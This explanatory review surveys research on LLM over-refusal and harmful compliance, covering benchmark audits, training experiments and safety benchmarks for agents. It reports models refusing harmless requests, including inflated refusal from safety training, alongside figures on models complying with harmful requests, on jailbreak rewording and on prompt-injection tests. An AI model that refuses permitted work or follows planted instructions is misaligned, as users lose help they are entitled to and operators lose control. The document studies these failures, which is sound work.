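The largest joint test so far found almost no link between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 open-weight models about 340,000 prompts each. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (a large set of harmful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups) and BOLD (harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia). Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled all 7.1 million replies.

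On OR-Bench, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032 (p = 0.89). These five models show how widely the combinations varied:

| Model | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Over-refusal, BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | 17.08% | 2.80% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% | 3.32% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
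| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% | 50.04% | 0.62% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% | 7.97% | 2.37% |

The harmful compliance rates of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B differ by about one reply in 655, so the two models would score about the same on a benchmark of harmful requests alone. But Llama refused 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen, including a request for help with a website for debate and free speech. Airavata, a model from India, often complied with harmful requests and often refused harmless ones.

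The correlation of −0.032 depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation is about −0.40 (p ≈ 0.08). Among the other 20 models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers, though the pattern is loose and could be due to chance. The rank correlation across all 21 models, which limits the influence of extreme values, is −0.31. The evidence fits a weak trade-off at least as well as no trade-off.

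Even a weak trade-off is far from the correlation of 0.89 that Cui and colleagues found with the same benchmark. One likely reason is that Cui and colleagues counted refusals for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that refuses readily will refuse more of everything, so the two refusal rates tend to rise together. For harmful prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, which a model can avoid without refusing, for example by correcting a false premise. They also used all 80,000 harmless prompts instead of the hard subset, and mostly tested smaller models. For someone choosing a product, unsafe content is the better measure, and by that measure a low harm score is a poor guide to how often a model will refuse harmless requests.

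The two judges agreed closely on refusals (r = 0.990 across models and benchmarks) but much less on harm (r = 0.356). They disagreed most about replies that included disclaimers or gave only indirect help. On ToxiGen, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Inconsistent judging weakens any measured correlation, so the true correlation between the two errors could be stronger.

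To settle which judge to trust, one of the researchers read 50 replies on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers are inconsistent with that description. Nobody can side with both judges when they disagree, so the judges must have agreed on at least 38 of the 50 replies.

The XSTest results also have a problem. The published rates are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless ones. Dividing by 250 would raise Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate from 4.22% to 7.6%. The OR-Bench rates don't have this problem.

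Seventeen of the 21 models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and several date from 2023 or 2024. All the prompts were in English. The results for Qwen and DeepSeek are enough to show that one error can occur without the other, but the study doesn't establish how closely the two are related in the large commercial models that most people use.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that each model family has stable refusal behavior, but the evidence is weak. Their own test of this claim wasn't statistically significant, and over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.12% in Llama-3-8B to 3.67% in Llama-3.1-8B. A buyer shouldn't assume that a new version refuses like the old one.

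### Uneven refusals about demographic groups

Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of all harmless ToxiGen prompts, but 16% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people.

Some groups appear in harmful prompts more often than others, and models refuse harmful prompts more often, so comparing groups fairly requires an adjustment. Al Hasan and Biswas calculated each group's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately, then combined the two in the same proportions for every group. For Llama-3-8B, this changed the rates by at most about one percentage point. The adjustment doesn't affect the gaps in refusals of harmless prompts, because those are calculated without the harmful prompts.

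The study's other claim about groups is that models protect disabled people less well from abusive content. Airavata fits this claim, with unsafe replies to 8.99% of the harmful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. Most of the other models don't fit it. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe replies on prompts about mental disability (0.05%) and its highest on those about Jewish people (0.59%), while Llama-3.1-8B did worst on prompts about women. The evidence that protection varies between groups is stronger than the evidence about which groups are less protected.

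### Rewording a harmless prompt

Benchmarks usually test each question in one wording, although a user who gets a refusal can rephrase it. Röttger and colleagues noticed that tiny changes to a prompt sometimes turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse. Llama 2 could also be inconsistent between similar topics. Without its system prompt, it gave instructions for building a weapon in Minecraft but refused, on ethical grounds, to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

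Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this on a larger scale. They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five rewordings of each by swapping words, changing the tone, or softening or hardening key terms. Automatic filters removed rewordings that differed too much in meaning or too little in spelling, which left about 10,000 prompts. All nine models they tested refused some prompts while answering others close in meaning.

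For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its neighbours, using the model's internal representation of the words, its next-word predictions and its overall uncertainty. They counted a refusal as severely confused if the average score reached 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals counted as severely confused |
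|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but by this measure Mistral's refusals were about a hundred times as likely to be severely confused. That gap is partly due to where the researchers set the threshold. The average scores differ only modestly, but Mistral's (0.737) is just under the 0.75 threshold and Qwen's (0.670) is well under it. The share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the outcome would be simpler and more useful to a developer, but Anonto and colleagues don't report it. They also detected refusals by keywords, the method that misclassified the condolences for the hamster, and their loose meaning filter could have let through some rewordings that changed the request slightly.

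Still, the basic finding is believable. If a second wording often works, an experienced user may lose ten seconds to an unjustified refusal, so the term c in the formula for value is small. But a newcomer may not know that rewording helps, and may leave.

Rewording also helps people with bad intentions. Mittal found that GPT-4.1 refused 67% of a set of plainly harmful prompts as first written, but only 23% of reworded versions. For o4-mini, the figures were 94% and 75%. A model that refuses inconsistently can therefore annoy honest users and still comply with harmful requests.

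### What companies report about their newest models

By autumn 2026, developers were reporting both errors in their system cards, though in forms that are hard to compare. Anthropic gives the clearest pair of numbers in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced undesirable replies to harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 0.34%. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts for a lower cutoff, and the trade-off looks very favorable, at least on Anthropic's own prompts. The harmless requests deal with sensitive topics, so the 0.34% comes from a harder mix than everyday use. Anthropic also reported "very low rates of over-refusal" in its June card for the preceding models.

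OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives less detail. It plots how safely models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones, and Astra beats GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both. Astra is also less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats, which make answers less helpful but don't count as refusals. The text gives no over-refusal rate. OpenAI built its main safety test from difficult real conversations that its earlier models had handled poorly, because older tests had become too easy to show progress. It warns that error rates on this test don't represent average traffic.

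Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model, reports only changes from the preceding version. The score on the main text safety test changed by 0.10%, and unjustified refusals remained "low", so readers can't work out either error rate.

A company can use these figures to tell whether its new model is better than its last one, but not whether it is better than another company's. Each company chose its own prompts and definition of an acceptable answer, and harm rates vary greatly with both. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful prompts and found that they complied fully or partly 21% of the time. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also don't account for the separate safeguards that can block requests in the live products.

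### Are borderline prompts too rare to matter?

A high refusal rate on borderline prompts might mean very little to ordinary users, because few of them ask a chatbot how to gut a fish or what James Bond's social security number is. Cui and colleagues largely accept this. They note that randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals, and that their hard subset exaggerates over-refusal because they selected prompts that models had refused.

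If q is the share of harmless requests that are borderline, the over-refusal rate in deployment is

f = q × f_borderline + (1 − q) × f_ordinary

Yu and colleagues' proposal to weight harmful requests by how common they are follows the same logic. A benchmark like OR-Bench estimates only f_borderline, but when q is small, the result depends mostly on f_ordinary.

This can even reverse a ranking. In the 21-model audit, Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese model, refused 5.63%. On the Wikipedia-based prompts in BOLD, Airavata refused 0.62% and Baichuan2 4.56%. Suppose that BOLD represents ordinary requests and that 1% of harmless requests are borderline. Airavata would then refuse about 1.0% of harmless requests and Baichuan2 about 4.6%, the opposite of their order on OR-Bench. OR-Bench would rank the two correctly only if more than about 10% of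 harmless requests were borderline. These numbers are only an illustration, because BOLD isn't a sample of what people ask chatbots either.

The objection is therefore right that nobody should quote a benchmark's over-refusal rate as the rate in deployment, but the benchmarks are still useful. If a model wrongly refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about five wrong refusals, too few to show what kind of mistake the model is making or whether the next version has fixed it. Borderline prompts produce wrong refusals more often, which gives developers enough of them to study. Harm benchmarks similarly collect harmful requests, which are also rare.

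The value of q also varies between users. It may be close to zero for someone who wants recipes and help with spreadsheets, but a crime novelist, a nurse on an addiction ward or a teacher preparing a lesson on genocide might often send borderline prompts. If q is 50%, and BOLD again stands in for ordinary requests, Llama-3-8B would refuse about 7% of a user's harmless requests, compared with less than 3% when q is close to zero.

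## Training experiments: does more safety training make a model less helpful?

In a training experiment, researchers start from a single model, change its training, and measure both errors before and after, so they can say what caused the difference.

Anthropic ran some early experiments of this kind, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Those who wanted help with a task picked the better reply, and those trying to provoke the model picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which predict how people would rate a reply, and then rewarded the assistant for replies that scored highly.

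A preference model trained only on choices about helpfulness did much worse than chance on choices about harmlessness, and vice versa, so the two goals clearly conflicted. At one stage the assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to their data. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough to get a very good harmlessness score, and because workers had picked the worse reply to each provocation, the data never showed what a good reply would look like. Training on a larger share of requests for help partly solved the problem.

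The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was also milder in larger models. Giving the harmlessness data ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest preference model and by only 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion parameters.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) used the same data to study 54 small preference models. Those trained only on harmlessness preferred the refusal for 94% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one. On average, the two-goal models got right only 57% of the helpfulness comparisons that at least one single-goal model got right. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, and these shared neurons pulled the model in opposite directions. The largest models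 may have less of this problem, given what Bai and colleagues found about size.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) using difficult jailbreak prompts. Attacks from one jailbreak collection then succeeded between 2% and 3% of the time, down from 11.5%. But refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from about 21% to between 74% and 84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to over 30%. Fine-tuning without the jailbreak data raised refusals of the jailbreak-style prompts by only 8 to 10 percentage points and hardly affected refusals of the plain ones, so most of the increase came from the jailbreak data.

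*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which safety training could make a model refuse harmless requests. Developers commonly train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Most of the words in those requests are harmless, but the model learns to associate them with refusing too. A model trained to refuse "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" may become more likely to refuse other requests containing "Can you help me" or "create a video". The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

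To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for how to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. GPT-4o also reworded each cleaned-up request in three ways, each less similar to the original. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the cleaned-up requests. Afterwards it refused 71% of them, but only 45% of the least similar rewordings. In a separate test on ordinary chat requests, a safety-trained Llama 2 tended to refuse requests whose internal representations were closer to those of the triggers.

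This suggests an obvious remedy, which is to train the model to answer the cleaned-up requests. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from a public collection called Alpaca. Both versions of the training used the same harmful requests and refusals:

| Share of prompts that Llama 3 refused | Before safety training | With general instructions | With matched harmless requests |
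|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.3% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Hard harmless prompts (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary chat requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |

The model trained with general instructions would score best of the three on a harm benchmark, but it also refused nearly every maths problem, and it refused OR-Bench's harmless prompts slightly more often than the harmful requests. The model trained with matched examples was far more usable, but it failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 1% for the model trained with general instructions. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but for this model refusals stayed above that level on every set of harmless prompts.

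The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because training on 22,000 general instructions should have prevented a refusal rate as high as 99.9%. Another team mixed 20,000 Alpaca instructions with 1,000 refusals, and their Llama 3 model refused 41% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which is high but far below 99.9%. The evidence that the wording matters is more convincing than the reported size of the improvement.

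### How one refusal makes another more likely

An October 2026 paper describes the same spread in terms of gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a training example would shift the model's parameters. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define a model's preference for refusing a borderline prompt x as

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

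A small training step on harmful requests changes m by about

η ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, g_harmful⟩

Here η is the step size, g_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful requests, and g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse x or to answer it. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. In Llama 2, g_harmful resembled g_refuse more than g_answer, so the product is positive. Learning to refuse a harmful request therefore also makes the model more likely to refuse x, even if no training example pairs x with a refusal.

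This effect is so strong partly because refusals are repetitive. The gradients from harmful requests point in a few similar directions and add up, while those from helpful answers are more scattered. The researchers also found that harmful and borderline prompts looked distinct in the middle layers of Llama 2 but overlapped more in later layers. This is weaker evidence than the gradients because it comes from two-dimensional plots.

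This account is compatible with refusal triggers. Shared wording is one reason why two prompts might have similar gradients, and under both accounts a model needs training in answering borderline prompts. Chen, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 500 examples, 100 of them borderline prompts with helpful answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version went from answering 26% of OR-Bench's hard prompts to answering 66%, and its score on JailbreakBench, a safety test, stayed at 96%. Their full method, GOAL, also removes the part of the borderline examples' gradients that lies along the main refusal directions, and trains the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently. GOAL raised the share answered to 77%, so ordinary fine-tuning on better data produced most of the gain. On Google's Gemma-7B, however, the same ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share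 of hard prompts answered from 62% to 58%.

### Contrastive refinement before safety training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* that training a model on harmful prompts strongly affected its responses to borderline ones, and that ordinary safety training did not weaken this link. They then used a two-stage method to try to separate the two kinds of prompt before teaching the model to refuse anything.

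1. The model processes 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. A contrastive loss, which is a penalty for representing members of different groups alike, pushes the two groups apart at a middle layer. The later layers stay fixed.
2. The model then goes through ordinary safety training on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

The control models went through the second stage only:

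| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused, without → with refinement | Safe replies to harmful prompts, without → with refinement | Win rate on general instructions, refined against unrefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

Over-refusal fell sharply. Safety dropped only slightly in the two larger models and improved in the smallest. The results on XSTest itself were even better, but they are weak evidence because the same prompts were part of the training. Simply adding those prompts to the ordinary safety training was less effective. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on OR-Bench to 47% but didn't help the other two models.

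The last column, however, shows that an LLM judge comparing replies to general instructions preferred those of the unrefined model slightly more often in two cases out of three. Llama's scores on some multiple-choice tests also fell, for example from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions. Since most requests are ordinary, slightly worse answers to them could outweigh the benefit to users of fewer refusals.

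Chen, Hao and colleagues retested contrastive refinement on three other models, using the same kinds of borderline data for every method they retrained. In all three models, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on OR-Bench's hard prompts by only 3 to 7 points and scored lower on safety. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the result still suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from including borderline examples.

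### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

All of these methods teach a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. OpenAI changed this goal with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with this sorting using o3, an earlier OpenAI model. o3 gave full electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question was purely technical, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

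Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples in which it answers fully, gives general guidance without the dangerous details, or declines with a reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, it writes its own replies and receives a reward

r = h × s

where s is the reply's safety and h its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. (This h is not the refusal rate of the earlier formulas.) Suppose that a complete but forbidden answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general guidance has h = 0.5 and s = 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentive differs from the one in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, where a bare refusal was already close to the best possible reply to a provocation.

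OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illegal activity. The old policy ruled out anything that came too close to instructions for wrongdoing, while under the new one the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable.

The researchers built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. An LLM judge scored both versions' replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. The judge also rated its safe replies as more helpful than the other version's.

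Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained replies. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

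This is probably the best evidence that a developer can improve helpfulness without giving up safety, because the prompts are real and the comparison is controlled. But the judge recorded only small gains in helpfulness on harmless and dual-use prompts. The large gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply with safety education scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore raise its helpfulness score a lot by refusing malicious requests more constructively, which does little for users with harmless requests.

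The judge also graded helpfulness only for safe replies. A reply that gives a user exactly what they wanted but violates the policy lowers the model's safety score and isn't counted in its helpfulness average. This makes sense for a developer, but it means the average doesn't measure how helpful the model's replies were to users overall.

Honest users can lose useful information, as the fireworks question shows. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for the public, points out that a flat refusal is unhelpful to someone trying to fix a fireworks display. GPT-5's reply to the technical version of the question withholds all the figures and recommends safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. That may well be the right policy, since a bomb-maker could ask the same thing, but o3's answer was more useful to a licensed technician. User studies would have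 to test whether users like such partial answers.

### Safety training of reasoning models

The trade-off is especially large in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with two versions safety-trained using the SafePath and STAR-1 methods. The original refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while the SafePath version refused 41.2% and the STAR-1 version refused 36.4%. Despite these extra refusals, both versions reliably refused harmful aims only when the text stated them outright, and were less reliable when they had to work out the aim from scattered fragments.

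Chen, Zhang and colleagues, whose PreSafe method makes a model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, also tested SafeChain, which trains a model on examples of safe reasoning. It had nearly the opposite effect to R2D:

| Training | DeepSeek-R1 14B: harmless refused | DeepSeek-R1 14B: harmful refused | Qwen3 8B: harmless refused | Qwen3 8B: harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.8% | 49.4% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
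| SafeChain | 1.0% | 47.1% | 11.0% | 40.7% |
| R2D | 37.2% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| PreSafe | 8.8% | 95.2% | 10.8% | 95.5% |

SafeChain nearly stopped the DeepSeek model from refusing harmless requests, but the model still refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. It made Qwen3's protection much worse and barely reduced its refusals of harmless requests. Across all six models in the study, SafeChain reduced these refusals in four and increased them in two. R2D gave strong protection, but the Qwen3 model trained with it refused nearly three quarters of the harmless requests. These were ordinary Alpaca instructions, not borderline prompts, so most users would find such a model useless. Even the original Qwen3 refused 11.8% of them, which seems implausibly high, so the differences between methods are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

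PreSafe gets its extra training signal from a small classifier that has learned which requests a safer model refuses. The safer model can be the same model with its reasoning switched off. When the researchers removed only this signal, one set of jailbreaks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter model 53.6% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the full method. Apparently, the way a developer uses safety data can matter as much as the decision to use it.

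Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks it doesn't refuse. R2D lowered mathematics and science scores in both of the models Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested for this, while SafeChain and PreSafe left them roughly unchanged. Researchers call such losses a safety tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the loss was greater when the safety examples, usually written by another model or a person, differed more from what the model would write. Rewriting the examples to match the model's style improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of safety data and 21.2% with another, without making the model less safe. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise many harmful requests.

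### How much of the trade-off is forced

Part of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is unavoidable. If a fireworks technician and a bomb-maker send the same words, training can't teach the model to tell them apart from the text alone, so the developer can only choose how much detail both of them get. Training that only makes a model more likely to refuse makes it safer but less helpful.

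Much of the over-refusal in these experiments, however, comes from crude training rather than a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness. PreSafe reduced both errors in both Qwen3 models. GOAL did the same in Gemma-7B, raising the share of hard harmless prompts answered from 62% to 70% and the JailbreakBench score from 90% to 97%.

A model that refuses more questions may still know the answers. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on cultural knowledge. Over successive training stages of the open model OLMo-32B, the model refused more sensitive questions, but its accuracy improved on the questions it still answered. Those stages included much more than safety training, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the result is consistent with the model withholding knowledge rather than losing it.

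Apart from OpenAI's, the recent experiments mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The conflict between safety and helpfulness may be weaker in large commercial models, as the 2022 results suggest, but this is hard to test because companies rarely publish two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training. The experiments also don't cover separate safety classifiers, which a company can retrain without changing the model.

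"Helpfulness" in this research usually means a low refusal rate, a benchmark score or an LLM judge's rating. Xue et al. and Lu et al. both counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, which misses vague or wrong answers. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a small Llama model complied with more harmful requests as fine-tuning went on, while a separate judge rated fewer of its replies harmful. OpenAI's human reviewers came closest to measuring user value, but they were recruited to judge replies to other people's prompts. In all of these experiments, researchers never asked the people who sent the requests whether the replies helped.

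## Do safety scores track capability and performance at real work?

Someone choosing a product compares finished models from different companies. Unlike the models in a controlled training experiment, these differ in size, data and much else besides their safety training. If the better models are better at everything, including safety tests, a good safety score will tend to go with usefulness even if safety training did nothing for users.

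### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Ren and colleagues used a three-step method to check how many safety tests work this way. They were worried about what they call safetywashing, presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
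2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. Model i's capability score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table.
3. For each safety test, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. It compares two rankings, and runs from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

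As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low. In these results, a higher score always means a safer or better model:

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Users' preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
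| Equal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack on HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA in effect test knowledge. A model needs knowledge to recognise that a popular belief is false or that an everyday act is wrong, and more capable models have more of it. Ren and colleagues tentatively separate such tests from tests of a model's tendencies, such as sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable.

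Resistance to jailbreaks also fell slightly as capability rose, possibly because weaker models can't follow an elaborate trick well enough to produce anything harmful. These correlations come from disguised requests, so they may not hold for plain ones. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking and counts wrong answers as safe, so models that know less about these subjects get better safety scores.

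The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It correlated with accuracy at 0.96 when measured by the Brier score, but at only 0.20 when measured by the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score combines calibration error with a penalty for being unsure. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time and one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time are both perfectly calibrated, but the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second.

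Developers sometimes report the wrong version of a safety test. The bias test BBQ has a question-answering version, which its designers included for comparison, and scores on it correlated with capability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety metric.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and they range from Mixtral 8x22B down to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Correlations across such a wide range are usually larger than among the few top models a buyer is likely to consider.

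### Why neither kind of score helps much

Let S be a model's safety score, C its capability and U its usefulness. If capability is the only thing that connects S and U, then roughly

ρ(S, U) = ρ(S, C) × ρ(C, U)

If Chatbot Arena ratings are used as a crude measure of usefulness, the correlation between capability and usefulness, ρ(C, U), is 0.62. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 0.81, so its correlation with usefulness should be about 0.81 × 0.62 = 0.50. Even so, a buyer who already knows the capability score learns nothing more about usefulness from TruthfulQA in this calculation. Capability is also the better predictor of the two, since the product can't exceed 0.62.

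For the jailbreak attack with the strongest correlation, the formula gives −0.27, which is weak and in the wrong direction. For the biology part of WMDP, it gives −0.54, which makes the score a fairly good predictor that the "safer" model will be the less useful one.

A safety score that rises with capability predicts usefulness only because capability does, and a score unrelated to capability predicts little about usefulness. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers design tests whose scores are unrelated to capability, because only those can show progress on safety itself. This seems like good advice for measuring safety, but if researchers follow it, their tests will become worse at predicting usefulness.

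Safety and usefulness may be connected by something other than capability. Over-refusal is the obvious candidate, since a model that gets its harm score by refusing readily will frustrate users however capable it is. The published correlations are compatible with this. If the correlation (ρ) is −0.43 between safety and capability and 0.62 between capability and usefulness for the same set of models, the correlation between safety and usefulness could be anything from −0.97 to +0.44. Narrowing that range requires comparing safety scores with usefulness among models of similar capability.

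### An audit of four safety tests for agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues made this comparison for AI agents. For their audit, they ran four safety benchmarks, using the official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

- **R-Judge** shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe.
- **InjecAgent** plants malicious instructions in the data that a tool returns and checks whether the model follows them.
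- **AgentHarm** asks the model to carry out harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task it completes.
- **AgentDojo** also tests planted instructions, but only five models have scores on it, too few to compare.

R-Judge therefore tests whether a model can recognise danger, while the other three test whether it acts safely. Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one of these scores in place of another.

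R-Judge turned out to have a problem of its own. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, a share π of 52.7%. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored between 0.30 and 0.57, lower than this program, although they could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

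F1 can also give very different real models similar scores. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B called nearly everything unsafe and recognised only 4% of the harmless records, which also works out to an F1 of about 0.70. A company using this Llama model to monitor an agent would get warnings about almost everything the agent did. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, which is close to the 0.50 a model would get by always answering "unsafe".

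As with calibration, the scoring formula determines how closely the test follows capability. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16.

### Low agreement between the tests

These five models, out of the 18 that completed the three larger benchmarks, show how differently the tests can rank the same model:

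| Model | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) | Planted instructions resisted (InjecAgent) | Harmful tasks left undone (AgentHarm) | Science questions right (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 32% | 89% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79% | 94% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 31% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 81% | 24% | 44% |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last at recognising harmless records. Its AgentHarm result may be partly due to incompetence, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Incompetence also affects its InjecAgent score, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. That score would be 12% if all the invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 74% if they all counted as safe.

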